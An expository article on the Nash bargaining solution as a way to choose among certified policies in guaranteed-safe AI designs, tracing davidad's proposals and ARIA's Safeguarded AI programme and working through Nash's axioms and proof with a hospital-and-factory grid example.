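# The Nash bargaining solution in guaranteed-safe AI: the case for it and the objections

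## What has to be decided when several parties specify one AI system?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposed designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that outsiders can check. The guarantee is either a proof that the system behaves acceptably or a reliable bound on the probability of harm. The intended uses include vehicles, medical diagnosis and power grids, where a failure hurts people who had no part in building the system. Those people also tend to want different things from it. On a shared grid, for example, one controller has to serve both a hospital that wants reserve capacity for emergencies and a factory that wants to run its furnaces at full load.

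The Nash bargaining solution is a candidate rule for settling such conflicts. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) as an account of how much satisfaction two rational people should expect from an opportunity to cooperate. For each proposal, the rule multiplies together the parties' gains compared with having no agreement, and it picks the proposal with the largest product. Why an AI system with a safety proof would need such a rule depends on what the proof covers.

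### What a safety certificate covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), defines the guaranteed-safe AI family of approaches by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, which results in a certificate that others can audit.

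Their appendix defines a policy as a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability distribution over the system's next action. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model. For a grid controller, the number might be the probability that the hospital never loses power during the year. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if the result lies in "some permissible set". If the modellers do not know the odds of an event, the world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of one.

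So a certificate supports the claim that a policy keeps the risk within a given bound if the world behaves as the model describes. It does not establish that the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once an hour for a year takes 8,760 steps. The minimum probability is then about 99 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 42 percent if ε is one in ten thousand, although the proof is equally valid in both cases.

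The certificate also does not establish that the specification captures what anyone wanted. The verifier takes the specification as given, so if its drafters forgot about noise and the price of electricity, a policy that is terrible on both can still pass.

### Why the proof leaves the choice open

Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification to work like a pass mark. A system could satisfy it completely, and would then be under no pressure to optimise further. An open-ended instruction to make things as good as possible would not qualify. A specification could be so tight that only one policy passes, but a bound on the probability of harm will usually admit many, and verification gives no basis for choosing among them.

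Electricity grid operators already face this problem. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers customers who both use and generate power, on a network that cannot accept everything they could generate, so the operator has to turn some of it away. The paper describes three ways of doing so within the same technical limits: minimise the total power wasted, minimise the largest individual cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts accepted, which engineers call proportional fairness.

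A made-up case shows how much these can differ. Two producers can supply 10 and 5 kilowatts, and the line carries 9. Minimizing the largest cut means cutting 3 from each, so the line accepts 7 kilowatts from the first and 2 from the second. Under proportional fairness, it accepts 4.5 kilowatts from each, so the second producer sells more than twice as much. Both plans fill the line exactly, so the minimum-waste rule rates them equally, and a proof that the line never overloads would hold for both.

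The parties can sometimes write the division into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, sketch a data centre whose specification includes allocating computing power "according to business agreements". A verifier can then check the shares as well as the safety properties. But the parties must negotiate those agreements first, and a proof that the system honours them doesn't help with the negotiation.

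The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does refer to this earlier step. Under it, the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Such criteria already exist in nuclear energy and aviation, where a common form is the societal risk curve. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes it as a plot of how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Such a curve could settle how much danger is tolerable, but not whether the hospital or the factory should benefit more among policies that are all safe enough. The definition doesn't include a formula for that choice either.

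Researchers still treat the matter as unfinished. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis of May 2026, lists aggregating stakeholders' preferences among the open challenges. It mentions "quantitative bargaining solutions" as one line of work, including for cases where information about those preferences is incomplete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise puts balancing competing preferences and building systems guaranteed to meet their specifications under separate research headings.

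### The bargaining problem

Bargaining theory gives the leftover choice a standard form. Narahari's lecture notes, *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (2012), reduce it to a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could jointly bring about. The disagreement point, or baseline, is the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from a policy is its expected utility under that policy minus its baseline utility.

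Take the hospital and the factory. Suppose three policies for their shared grid have passed the same safety bound. Policy P holds a large reserve for the hospital and interrupts the factory often, policy R lets the factory run almost without interruption and leaves the hospital a thin reserve, and policy Q lies between them. If the two cannot agree, the present arrangement continues; how anyone fixes that baseline, and whether a party can shift it, is a dispute of its own. Measured from the baseline, the gains are:

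| Policy | Hospital's gain | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are utilities in the technical sense, which means they represent preferences between gambles. The hospital assigns 10 to P and 6 to Q because it would be indifferent between getting Q for certain and taking a 60 percent chance of P with a 40 percent chance of the baseline. Likewise, the factory's 4 for Q means that it would be indifferent between Q and a two-thirds chance of R with a one-third chance of the baseline. As Nash noted, such preferences determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit, which can be chosen freely. Here the zero is set at the baseline, but the unit is still free, so one could double all the factory's numbers and still describe its preferences correctly.

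The parties can also agree to choose among the three options at random. A coin toss between P and Q, for example, gives the hospital an expected gain of 8 and the factory 2.5. By varying the odds, they can reach any point on the straight line between P and Q, or between any other pair. Nash could therefore assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. He accepted that a fair bargain might then be a lottery over who benefits.

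An AI controller often needs no coin toss at the start, because its policy can randomise as it goes. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies a similar case, in which several parties share a single model of how the system's actions change the world but each has its own reward function. It describes a policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. The possible frequencies form a convex solid with flat faces. Each party's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the possible combinations of the parties' rewards also form a convex set.

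A mixture of certified policies remains certified if the specification is a bound on the probability of harm. If P and Q each carry a risk below one in a million, a lottery between them carries the average of the two risks, which is also below one in a million. Mixing can violate other specifications. A requirement that the controller always react the same way to the same situation could hold for P and for Q but fail for a coin toss between them. The example allows all mixtures, so it assumes a specification that mixing preserves.

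In a plot with the hospital's gain on the horizontal axis and the factory's on the vertical axis, the baseline is at the origin and P is far to the right and low down. The outer edge of the feasible set rises leftward in a straight line from P to Q, then continues at a gentler slope to R. From P to Q the hospital gives up 4 units and the factory gains 3, while from Q to R the hospital gives up 5 more and the factory gains only 2. The region's other two sides connect P and R to the baseline.

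Every point on the two line segments from P to Q and from Q to R is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no party can do better without another doing worse. Points inside the region are not. For instance, an even lottery between P and R gives the hospital 5.5 and the factory 3.5, and both would prefer Q. Requiring Pareto optimality therefore narrows the choice to these segments, but doesn't rule out either P or R.

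The position of the edge depends partly on the safety bound. If the bound is tightened until R fails, the factory's best possible gain falls from 6 to 4 while the hospital's stays at 10. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when AI systems serve people with different values, researchers should report who defines a safety constraint and whether it weighs more heavily on some groups. It adds that in high-stakes settings the constraint and the aggregation rule may both need a public or institutional justification. These justifications would have to be separate, because a good argument for the constraint is not an argument for the aggregation rule.

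A single feasible set also requires the parties to accept the same world model, or at least to agree to use its probabilities. If the hospital expects a harsh winter and the factory a mild one, they may disagree about what either of them would get from Q, even before they consider how to share.

### Four rules for choosing a point

Four rules are the main candidates for picking one point on the frontier:

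- The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible point that maximises the product of all parties' gains, a formula that Nash derived from a few axioms.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, is the best feasible point at which every party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.
- The egalitarian solution is the best feasible point at which all parties' gains are equal.
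- The utilitarian sum picks the policy with the largest total utility.

The third has a variant that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), on training AI systems from the feedback of several parties, calls this variant "egalitarian". The two versions differ when exact equality would mean giving up a gain for one party that leaves no other party worse off. They agree on the grid frontier, because more for one party there always means less for the other.

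The first rule, the Nash rule, was already used in the example of the producers on the 9-kilowatt line, where it was called proportional fairness. Proportional fairness maximises a sum of logarithms, which is the same as maximising a product. It is therefore the Nash rule with zero accepted power as the baseline, provided each producer values every kilowatt equally. The even split has a product of 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25, compared with 14 for the split into 7 and 2.

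*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the outcomes of different bargaining rules can be for two parties, with each party's utility rescaled so that its largest possible gain is 1. In the worst case, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky points lie about 0.37 apart on that scale, and the utilitarian point can lie about 0.71 from either. The 0.37 distance occurs when the second party can have its full gain of 1 as long as the first gets no more than one half, and each extra unit for the first beyond that reduces the second's gain by two units. The Nash solution then gives the first party one half and the second 1, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds, leaving the second party a third short of its largest possible gain.

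## Who proposed bargaining for these designs, and did they mean the Nash product?

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI includes none of these four rules. The idea of adding a bargaining step goes back at least to 2022, when it was proposed by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad. He is also the first author of the position paper that set out the definition. His first outline left the choice of rule open, but in 2023 he named the Nash bargaining solution as the rule he wanted. The official documents of the British research programme he went on to direct also left the choice open.

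### The bargaining solver

In December 2022, davidad published the outline in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He asked how to build an AI system that, without causing a catastrophe itself, ends "the acute risk period", the years in which somebody could still deploy a catastrophically unsafe AI. He proposed dividing the work among many AI services and human reviewers, with results that people can inspect, so that no single agent does everything.

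Some of these services help people write the world model. Others, which he called elicitors, help the parties state their preferences in the model's formal language. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, then looks for policies that do well under different weightings of those preferences.

This produces a menu of policies, and a component called the bargaining solver chooses from it. The solver "calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy" and then "selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution". It takes any random numbers it needs from a verifiable source, such as the public randomness service drand. If the solution is a lottery between two policies, the party that loses the draw can then check that nobody rigged it.

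For the hospital and the factory, the solver's input would be the table of gains from P, Q and R. Requiring Pareto optimality wouldn't determine which rule the solver applies, because all four rules pick Pareto-optimal points here (the utilitarian sum, for instance, picks P). The outline's wording is therefore compatible with any of the four.

The parties also review the policy that the solver chooses. They receive reports on it and on where the world is heading without it, and then decide together whether to deploy it. Davidad suggested a weighted majority vote for this, or any procedure that a weighted majority prefers. Under such a vote, a majority could deploy a policy over the objection of a party that had come to expect a loss from it, so any protection the bargaining rule gives each party would depend on the solver having the right numbers.

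### Whose goals count, and for how much

In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained the proposal more fully in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on discussions with davidad, who proofread the text. They expected the parties' requirements to conflict most of the time, which is why the design needs a bargain. Their description of the solver matches the original and adds no formula.

The appendix gives more detail in davidad's answer to a question about governance. He would collect separate goal specifications "and even differing world-models" from the parties, then apply a bargaining solution to the Pareto-optimal policies. The hospital and the factory would no longer have to accept the same probabilities. Each could use its own model to calculate its expected utility from P, Q and R, and the solver would still receive one number per party and policy.

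This has a drawback that the answer doesn't discuss. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of a harsh winter at 80 percent and the factory puts it at 20 percent. A policy that gives the hospital all the spare power in a harsh winter, and the factory all of it in a mild one, looks excellent to both, because each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of getting all the spare power. They can't both be right. The solver would record a large mutual gain, much of which exists only because the parties disagree about the weather. Such disagreement is easier to handle in the safety proof, since a verifier could require the bound on harm to hold under every party's model.

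Davidad favored bargaining partly for political reasons. He argued that governments and companies would be more willing to develop a safer AI together, instead of racing, if they had a good account of how the result would be governed "in a way that is better for everyone than the status quo". He acknowledged that this argument works only on decision-makers who believe that even the winner of a race runs a real risk of catastrophe. He also thought that bargaining would let advocates of regulation appeal to fairness and public benefit as well as to safety.

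Kolly and Segerie were less sure. Among their main criticisms is that the plan puts a "political bargain in place of outer alignment", which is the task of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people really want. They listed four unsolved questions:

- Who are the parties? They could be countries, companies, religions, ethnic groups or generations, including people not yet born.
- Who represents each of them?
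- How much weight does each one get?
- How does anyone measure what each party gains or loses in each scenario?

A bargaining formula can't settle the first three questions, and whether an outcome is fair depends heavily on who was included. The fourth question is where a table like the hospital and factory's would come from. The example supplies the numbers, but in practice someone would have to get them from institutions that may never have thought about lotteries between blackouts.

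Davidad conceded part of this. He wrote that his approach requires "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and he mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. The term "high-bargaining-power" suggests that he did not expect all parties to count equally. The plain Nash product counts them equally, so he may have had in mind a weighted version, in which some parties' gains get larger exponents.

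The mechanism was still unfinished. The explanation includes a timetable under which AI laboratories would commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and it lists a fleshed-out bargaining mechanism, "a bit like the S-process", among the things needed by then. The S-process is how the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable grant-maker, divides money among applicants when its assessors value them differently. That comparison doesn't point to the Nash product in particular.

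### The texts that name Nash

The name appears a month later, in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, which Turan, Collins and colleagues published in May 2023. This was a plan from the AI Objectives Institute to which davidad and Segerie both contributed. It proposed starting with modest applications such as participatory budgeting, research funding and safer electricity grids. In the simplest version, a panel of experts would serve as the world model by writing down what they expect each option to lead to. Software would ask participants which features of a decision they care about, propose a way to measure each feature (the Gini coefficient for fairness, for instance), and ask how much weight each should get.

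The roadmap describes automated Nash bargaining as "a promising approach" to turning the collected preferences into a group decision. Davidad had already written code for two parties that maximised the "Nash welfare function", which is the Nash product, with a "random dictator" as the baseline.

A random dictator is a lottery over who decides. In the grid example, a fair coin picks either the hospital, which would choose P, or the factory, which would choose R. Measured from the present arrangement, the hospital's expected gain is 5.5 and the factory's is 3.5. If these expected gains are the baseline, Q is worth only half a unit more to each party, so its Nash product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A lottery that selects Q about 98 percent of the time and P otherwise does slightly better, at about 0.255. If the present arrangement is the baseline, Q itself is the best choice, with a product of 6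 × 4, or 24. The two baselines lead to almost the same decision here, but may not in other cases.

Turan and colleagues also described a two-stage method for choosing among separate options with no compromises between them. The first stage lists all the Pareto-optimal options, or a representative sample of them. The second assigns each a probability, choosing the probabilities that maximize the Nash product. For the grid, the first stage would return P, Q and R, and the second would return a lottery like the one just described. This proposal is more definite than the 2022 solver, and because it can produce a lottery, a design of this kind would need a trustworthy source of random numbers.

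Davidad himself endorsed Nash bargaining in August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which gives his intended solutions to thirteen problems. The last concerns fairness. He wrote that people who propose to use AI to end the acute risk period are obliged to come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". His solution was to accept different models and specifications from all parties and "search for a Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy".

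A reader objected in the comments that a random dictator is a dangerous baseline when the dictator commands a powerful AI. If even a few people want to see heretics tortured, everyone else has to make concessions to avoid the chance that one of those few wins the draw. As clarified in the reply, the dictator chooses only among Pareto improvements on a world with "no superintelligence". This rules out hurting heretics, who would be worse off than they would have been without the AI. The restriction changes nothing in the grid example, since P and R both leave each party better off than the present arrangement. The reader answered that if two people's hatreds were sufficiently opposed, there could still be no Pareto improvements to choose from.

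By 2023, davidad did mean the Nash product. He said he chose it because it "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality", but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would fit that description about as well. He also wanted the improvements to be fair "both by their own lights and from a depersonalized well-being perspective". The Nash product uses only what each party wants by its own lights, whereas a depersonalised measure of well-being seems to compare one person's welfare with another's.

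The fuller case for the rule therefore has to be reconstructed from three arguments in bargaining theory: the Nash product needs no comparison of utilities between people, it protects each party against loss, and it follows from a few axioms. Davidad's insistence on Pareto improvements comes close to the second argument. The other two appear in neither the roadmap nor the list, and his choice of the rule is not evidence that he chose it for those reasons.

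Not everyone who works on guaranteed-safe AI has expressed this preference. Turan, Collins and Segerie put their names to a text that calls Nash bargaining promising. In 2022, davidad drew on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries between agents. Critch reviewed the roadmap, but that doesn't mean he endorsed every part of it. Garrabrant has made his own arguments for the Nash product. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* commits its many co-authors only to collective deliberation about risk.

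The prototype seems to have made little progress. In a later review of Kolly and Segerie's post, one of the two called the lack of prototypes his main concern about the agenda. He thought people at the AI Objectives Institute had tried something, but he knew of nothing they had made public.

### What the British programme asked for

Davidad took his plan to ARIA, the British research agency, and became director of its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2024 he published the programme thesis that Ammann later replaced. The thesis has an area of work called the "sociotechnical gate" in place of the 2022 outline's solver. The people working on it were to organise deliberation about acceptable risks, decide whether each deployment or publication should go ahead, and "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML". Multi-objective certifiable ML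 means training AI systems that pursue several goals at once and can be proven safe.

According to the thesis, the gate is needed because a method for making AI systems provably follow any specification is risky in itself. The people it affects may have had no say in the specification. But the test for approving a deployment is that "benefits exceed risks in expectation", and a policy could pass it while leaving one party worse off, as long as the others gained enough. A bargaining solution would have to protect each party from that outcome.

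The thesis does mention Nash, but in an unrelated sense. Davidad hoped that proof of a workable method would create a "cooperative Nash equilibrium" among the countries and companies developing AI. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. It predicts what self-interested players will do, and the outcome can be bad for all of them. The Nash bargaining solution, by contrast, is a rule for choosing an agreement, and it always selects a Pareto-optimal one.

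The methods listed in the thesis include social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, told specialists on a mailing list about social choice and AI safety that davidad had personally expressed an interest in working with them.

In October of that year, ARIA called for proposals on the social side of the programme, offering £3.4 million to between two and six teams. The choice of rule was one of the open problems. ARIA asked which "social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions" could best deal with irreconcilable differences in the parties' goals, preferences and tolerance for risk. The breadth of the question suggests that ARIA had not already settled on the Nash product.

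The call gave two examples of useful work. The first concerns specifications that require a system to reach some states and avoid others. Different parties will name different states, so researchers would look for a way to combine their demands into one score for each possible course of events. In the second, which is closer to the original solver, a team would explore the Pareto-optimal policies by reinforcement learning from existing data, then find one that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". ARIA left the choice of bargaining solution to the team.

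ARIA later funded six teams. Markus Brill leads one of them, and its other members are Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wes Holliday. The team aims to draw on social choice theory to develop ways of eliciting and combining people's views on acceptable risk thresholds and safety conditions. Social choice theory includes voting rules, many of which need only each participant's ranking of the options and no baseline, so the project isn't committed to bargaining, let alone to the Nash solution.

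Brill's team also wants to combine views about the specification, which is an earlier decision than the choice among finished policies that Davidad's solver made. On the shared grid, the hospital might want a much lower limit on the risk of a blackout than the factory is willing to pay for. They would have to settle this before anyone knows which of P, Q and R can be certified, so they couldn't yet fill in a table of gains. They might then need a second agreement to choose among the policies that pass.

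Boehmer has also worked on who gets a say in AI development. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective decisions arise throughout an AI system's development, from whether to build it at all to the choice of data, labels and training objectives. The parties may deserve different weights at different stages. Bachmann and colleagues would have the public set those weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot override public input on technical grounds. This outlines a possible answer to Kolly and Segerie's third question, but the paper doesn't propose specific procedures.

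### After the change of direction

In November 2025 the programme changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's interview with davidad, explains why the agency stopped its machine-learning area just before applications closed for the main grant, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. Davidad said every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that the agency would probably not have chosen a winner.

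The sociotechnical gate was originally part of the machine-learning area. By the 2024 call, ARIA had moved this work to the area that builds the programme's tools, where it continued after the cancellation. Training multi-objective systems, which the bargaining solutions were supposed to help with, lost its dedicated funding.

ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now backing eight projects with £22 million. Conflicts between parties are probably milder in cybersecurity, because nearly everyone who relies on a firewall wants it to keep intruders out, while the users of a power grid compete for the same electricity.

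Davidad has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist, has succeeded him as director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann mentions bargaining only briefly, among the open challenges, and doesn't say which solution she favours.

Part of davidad's original motive has weakened since 2023, when he expected a fair bargain to help bring rival governments and companies into one coalition. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on his method has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. She cares about the parties' preferences for the sake of legitimacy, and says the specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That standard applies to a single hospital and factory as much as to a coalition of states, but it is harder to meet with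 a formula, because people's preferences on reflection may differ from the ones they bring to the negotiation.

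## How does the Nash product follow from simple axioms?

Nash started from conditions that an agreement between two rational people should meet, and proved that maximising the product of their gains is the only rule that meets all of them. The proof takes less than a page and uses little more than a straight line and symmetry.

### The axioms

A bargaining rule F takes a feasible set S and a baseline d and returns one point of S, written F(S, d). For two parties, a point x = (x₁, x₂) lists the utility of each. The set S is convex, has finite size and includes its own edges, and at least one point in it is better than the baseline for both parties. The axioms are these:

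- Pareto optimality: if S contains a point y with y₁ > x₁ and y₂ > x₂, then F(S, d) is not x. The parties never settle for something when both could do better.
- Symmetry: if S stays the same when the two coordinates swap places, and d₁ = d₂, then F gives both parties the same utility.
- Scale invariance: if every utility xᵢ in S and d becomes aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, then the coordinates of the chosen point change by the same formula. The rule therefore still selects the same policy.
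- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if S lies inside a larger set T with the same baseline, and F(T, d) is in S, then F(S, d) = F(T, d).

Nash listed only three of these axioms as assumptions about the solution. He derived scale invariance from his account of utility, in which the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. He took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. For independence, he argued that if two people would agree on a bargain when all of T is available, and S contains that bargain, they should be willing to agree in advance to consider only S. Critics have attacked independence more than any other axiom.

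The notation also contains an assumption that isn't on the list. F takes only utilities as input, so it must treat two disputes with the same utilities in the same way. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that this feature, known as welfarism, has drawn criticism. F would choose the same point even if the hospital's 6 units came from nicer lobby lighting instead of reserve power for the operating theatres.

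### The proof for two parties

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It chooses the point of S that maximises (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) among those that leave neither party below its baseline.

This rule satisfies the axioms. Two different points can't tie for the largest product, because the point halfway between them would have a larger one (gains of 2 and 8 tie with gains of 8 and 2, but 5 and 5 beats both). So in a symmetric set, the winning point must give both parties equal gains, since otherwise its mirror image would tie with it. An improvement for both parties would raise the product, so the winner is Pareto-optimal. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change the winner, and neither does removing losing points.

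The harder part is to show that no other rule will do. Let F be any rule that satisfies the axioms.

We first choose convenient units. Subtracting each party's baseline utility moves the baseline to (0, 0). Dividing each party's gains by its gain at the product-maximising point then moves that point to (1, 1). F still selects the same policy because of scale invariance. On the grid, we divide the hospital's gains by 6 and the factory's by 4, so Q becomes (1, 1), P becomes roughly (1.67, 0.25) and R becomes roughly (0.17, 1.5).

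In these units, no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose some point y did. A lottery with probability t of y and probability 1 − t of (1, 1) would also be feasible, and the product of the two expected gains would be

1 + t(y₁ + y₂ − 2) + t²(y₁ − 1)(y₂ − 1).

The middle term is positive by the assumption about y. The last term may be negative, but it shrinks faster than the middle one as t gets smaller, so the product is greater than 1 for a small enough t. That is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product of all feasible points, and its product is 1.

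Suppose a fourth policy gave the hospital 2.2 and the factory 0.3 in the new units. Its product would be only 0.66, compared with 1 for Q, but its coordinates would add up to 2.5, compared with 2 for Q. A lottery with a 10 percent chance of this policy and a 90 percent chance of Q would give 1.12 and 0.93, with a product of about 1.04. If such a policy existed, Q would therefore not be the product-maximising point.

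The feasible set of the grid therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). (If some policies left a party below its baseline, the proof would need a larger symmetric shape. Nash used a square.) The triangle is its own mirror image, so symmetry requires F to choose a point with equal coordinates. Pareto optimality requires that point to be (1, 1), the farthest such point from the origin.

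The triangle contains the feasible set, and the feasible set contains (1, 1). By independence, F must choose (1, 1) from the feasible set too. In the original units this point is Q, which completes the proof.

No certified policy delivers most of the outcomes in the triangle. In the original units, two of its corners give the hospital 12 and the factory nothing, or the factory 8 and the hospital nothing, and neither is achievable. The proof establishes what the parties would choose in an imaginary symmetric dispute, then uses the independence axiom to apply that answer to the actual one. People who dislike the conclusion therefore usually challenge that axiom.

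### The result on the grid

The Nash products of the three policies are 10 for P, 24 for Q and 6 for R. Lotteries don't improve on Q. A lottery that gives P probability t and Q the rest has a product of 24 − 2t − 12t², and the same lottery with R in place of P has a product of 24 − 8t − 10t². Both products fall as t rises from zero. Every other feasible point is worse for both parties than one of these lotteries.

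Moving 1 percent of the probability from Q to P raises the hospital's gain by 0.04, or 0.67 percent, and lowers the factory's by 0.03, or 0.75 percent. Moving it from Q to R instead raises the factory's gain by 0.5 percent and lowers the hospital's by 0.83 percent. The Nash rule picks the point where no small shift would raise one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Percentages don't depend on the unit of measurement, so the rule doesn't need a common unit for the two parties' gains.

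The comparison with P is close. If P gave the factory 1.5 instead of 1, the rule would choose a lottery with a 5 percent chance of P instead of choosing Q for certain. An error of half a unit in the factory's stated preferences would therefore change the chosen policy, though only slightly.

### What each axiom contributes

Pareto optimality is almost redundant. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) replaced it with the requirement that both parties end up above the baseline, and got the same theorem. Neither condition implies the other, but Roth's concerns each party separately, and theorists usually consider it more elementary. Suppose a rule chose gains of (3, 2) on the grid, although Q gives (6, 4). Halve every gain in the feasible set. The halved set fits inside the original, because an even lottery between a policy and the baseline halves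 that policy's gains, and it contains (3, 2), which is half of Q. Independence therefore requires the rule to choose (3, 2) from the halved set, but scale invariance requires it to choose (1.5, 1), half of its first choice. The same contradiction arises for any wasteful choice that leaves both parties with some gain.

The symmetry axiom only makes the parties' weights equal. *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) describes a later result of Roth's. If both parties must gain and the rule satisfies scale invariance and independence, it maximises a weighted product, in which each party's gain has a fixed positive exponent. A designer who wanted some stakeholders to count for more, as davidad apparently did, could therefore drop symmetry and keep the rest of the theory. If the hospital's exponent were twice the factory's, the rule would choose a lottery with a 39 percent chance of P and otherwise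 Q, for gains of about 7.6 and 2.8. The designer would have to choose the exponents on grounds other than the axioms.

The other two axioms, scale invariance and independence, do the most to narrow the choice to the Nash product. Without scale invariance, the remaining axioms would also allow the egalitarian solution on feasible sets shaped like the grid's, and the utilitarian sum, leaving ties aside. Without independence, they would also allow the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

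The proof extends to n parties almost unchanged. The product-maximising point becomes (1, 1, …, 1), and no feasible point has coordinates adding up to more than n. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) describes another proof for n parties, which makes it clearer where the product comes from. A version of independence that allows for ties, together with efficiency and continuity, implies that the rule picks the top of a single ranking of all possible outcomes. Multiplying a party's gains by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm. If such changes of unit make no difference, the ranking can depend only on the differences between logarithms, so it must be given by a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent to a weighted Nash product. This proof needs no lotteries, so it also covers safety specifications that don't permit random mixtures.

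In groups of more than two, unlike in pairs, some members can sometimes do better by leaving the Nash agreement and making their own. Treutlein (2023) shows this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate. The axioms don't prevent it because they cover only agreement among everyone and no agreement at all.

The theorem supports different conclusions depending on how one reads the axioms. According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can describe what negotiators will do or recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator would. The descriptive reading can be tested. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had people bargain freely in a laboratory and found that the agreements fitted efficiency, symmetry and independence, but not scale invariance. A working-paper version,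 *On the empirical validity of axioms in unconstrained bargaining* (2017), reports that the egalitarian solution was the most frequent agreement. Real parties may well expect equal gains, then, and need persuading to accept Q, which gives them 6 and 4.

Evidence about how people bargain counts less against the theorem as a recommendation, since people can bargain in ways they wouldn't defend. A designer who accepts all four axioms must choose the Nash solution. But each axiom then needs its own moral or practical argument. Equal bargaining skill, for example, is not a reason to give a hospital and a factory equal weight.

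### What hard bargaining would produce

The axioms don't explain how the parties would reach Q, so Nash derived the solution a second time, from a model of negotiation, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). In the game, as Binmore describes it, both parties name a demand at the same moment. Each gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible, and otherwise both get the baseline. If the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands is sharp, every efficient division that gives both a gain is a Nash equilibrium, so the game has no single outcome. Nash therefore made the boundary slightly uncertain. A party that raises its demand by 1 percent then also raises the risk of incompatible demands, and the two effects balance for both parties only near the point with the largest product.

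Most real negotiations involve offers and counter-offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal. He looked for strategies without empty threats, meaning that each player would want to carry out its plan at every stage. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this game to Nash's rule. In one of their two models, the players want to settle because they dislike waiting, and in the other because they fear that the talks will break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided the utilities and the baseline are chosen to match the source of that pressure.

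The version with breakdowns has a short proof, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give in general form. Suppose that after each refusal the talks collapse with probability p, and both parties are left with the baseline. When the hospital makes a proposal, it offers the factory just enough to make refusal pointless, which is 1 − p times what the factory would get by refusing and proposing next. The factory does the same when its turn comes. Let the hospital's proposal give gains of (h, f) and the factory's (h′, f′). Then f = (1 − p)f′ and h′ = (1 − p)h, so

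h × f = h × (1 − p)f′ = h′ × f′.

The two proposals have the same Nash product. Both lie on the outer edge of the feasible set, on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest. As p falls towards zero, the gap between them closes, so both converge to that point.

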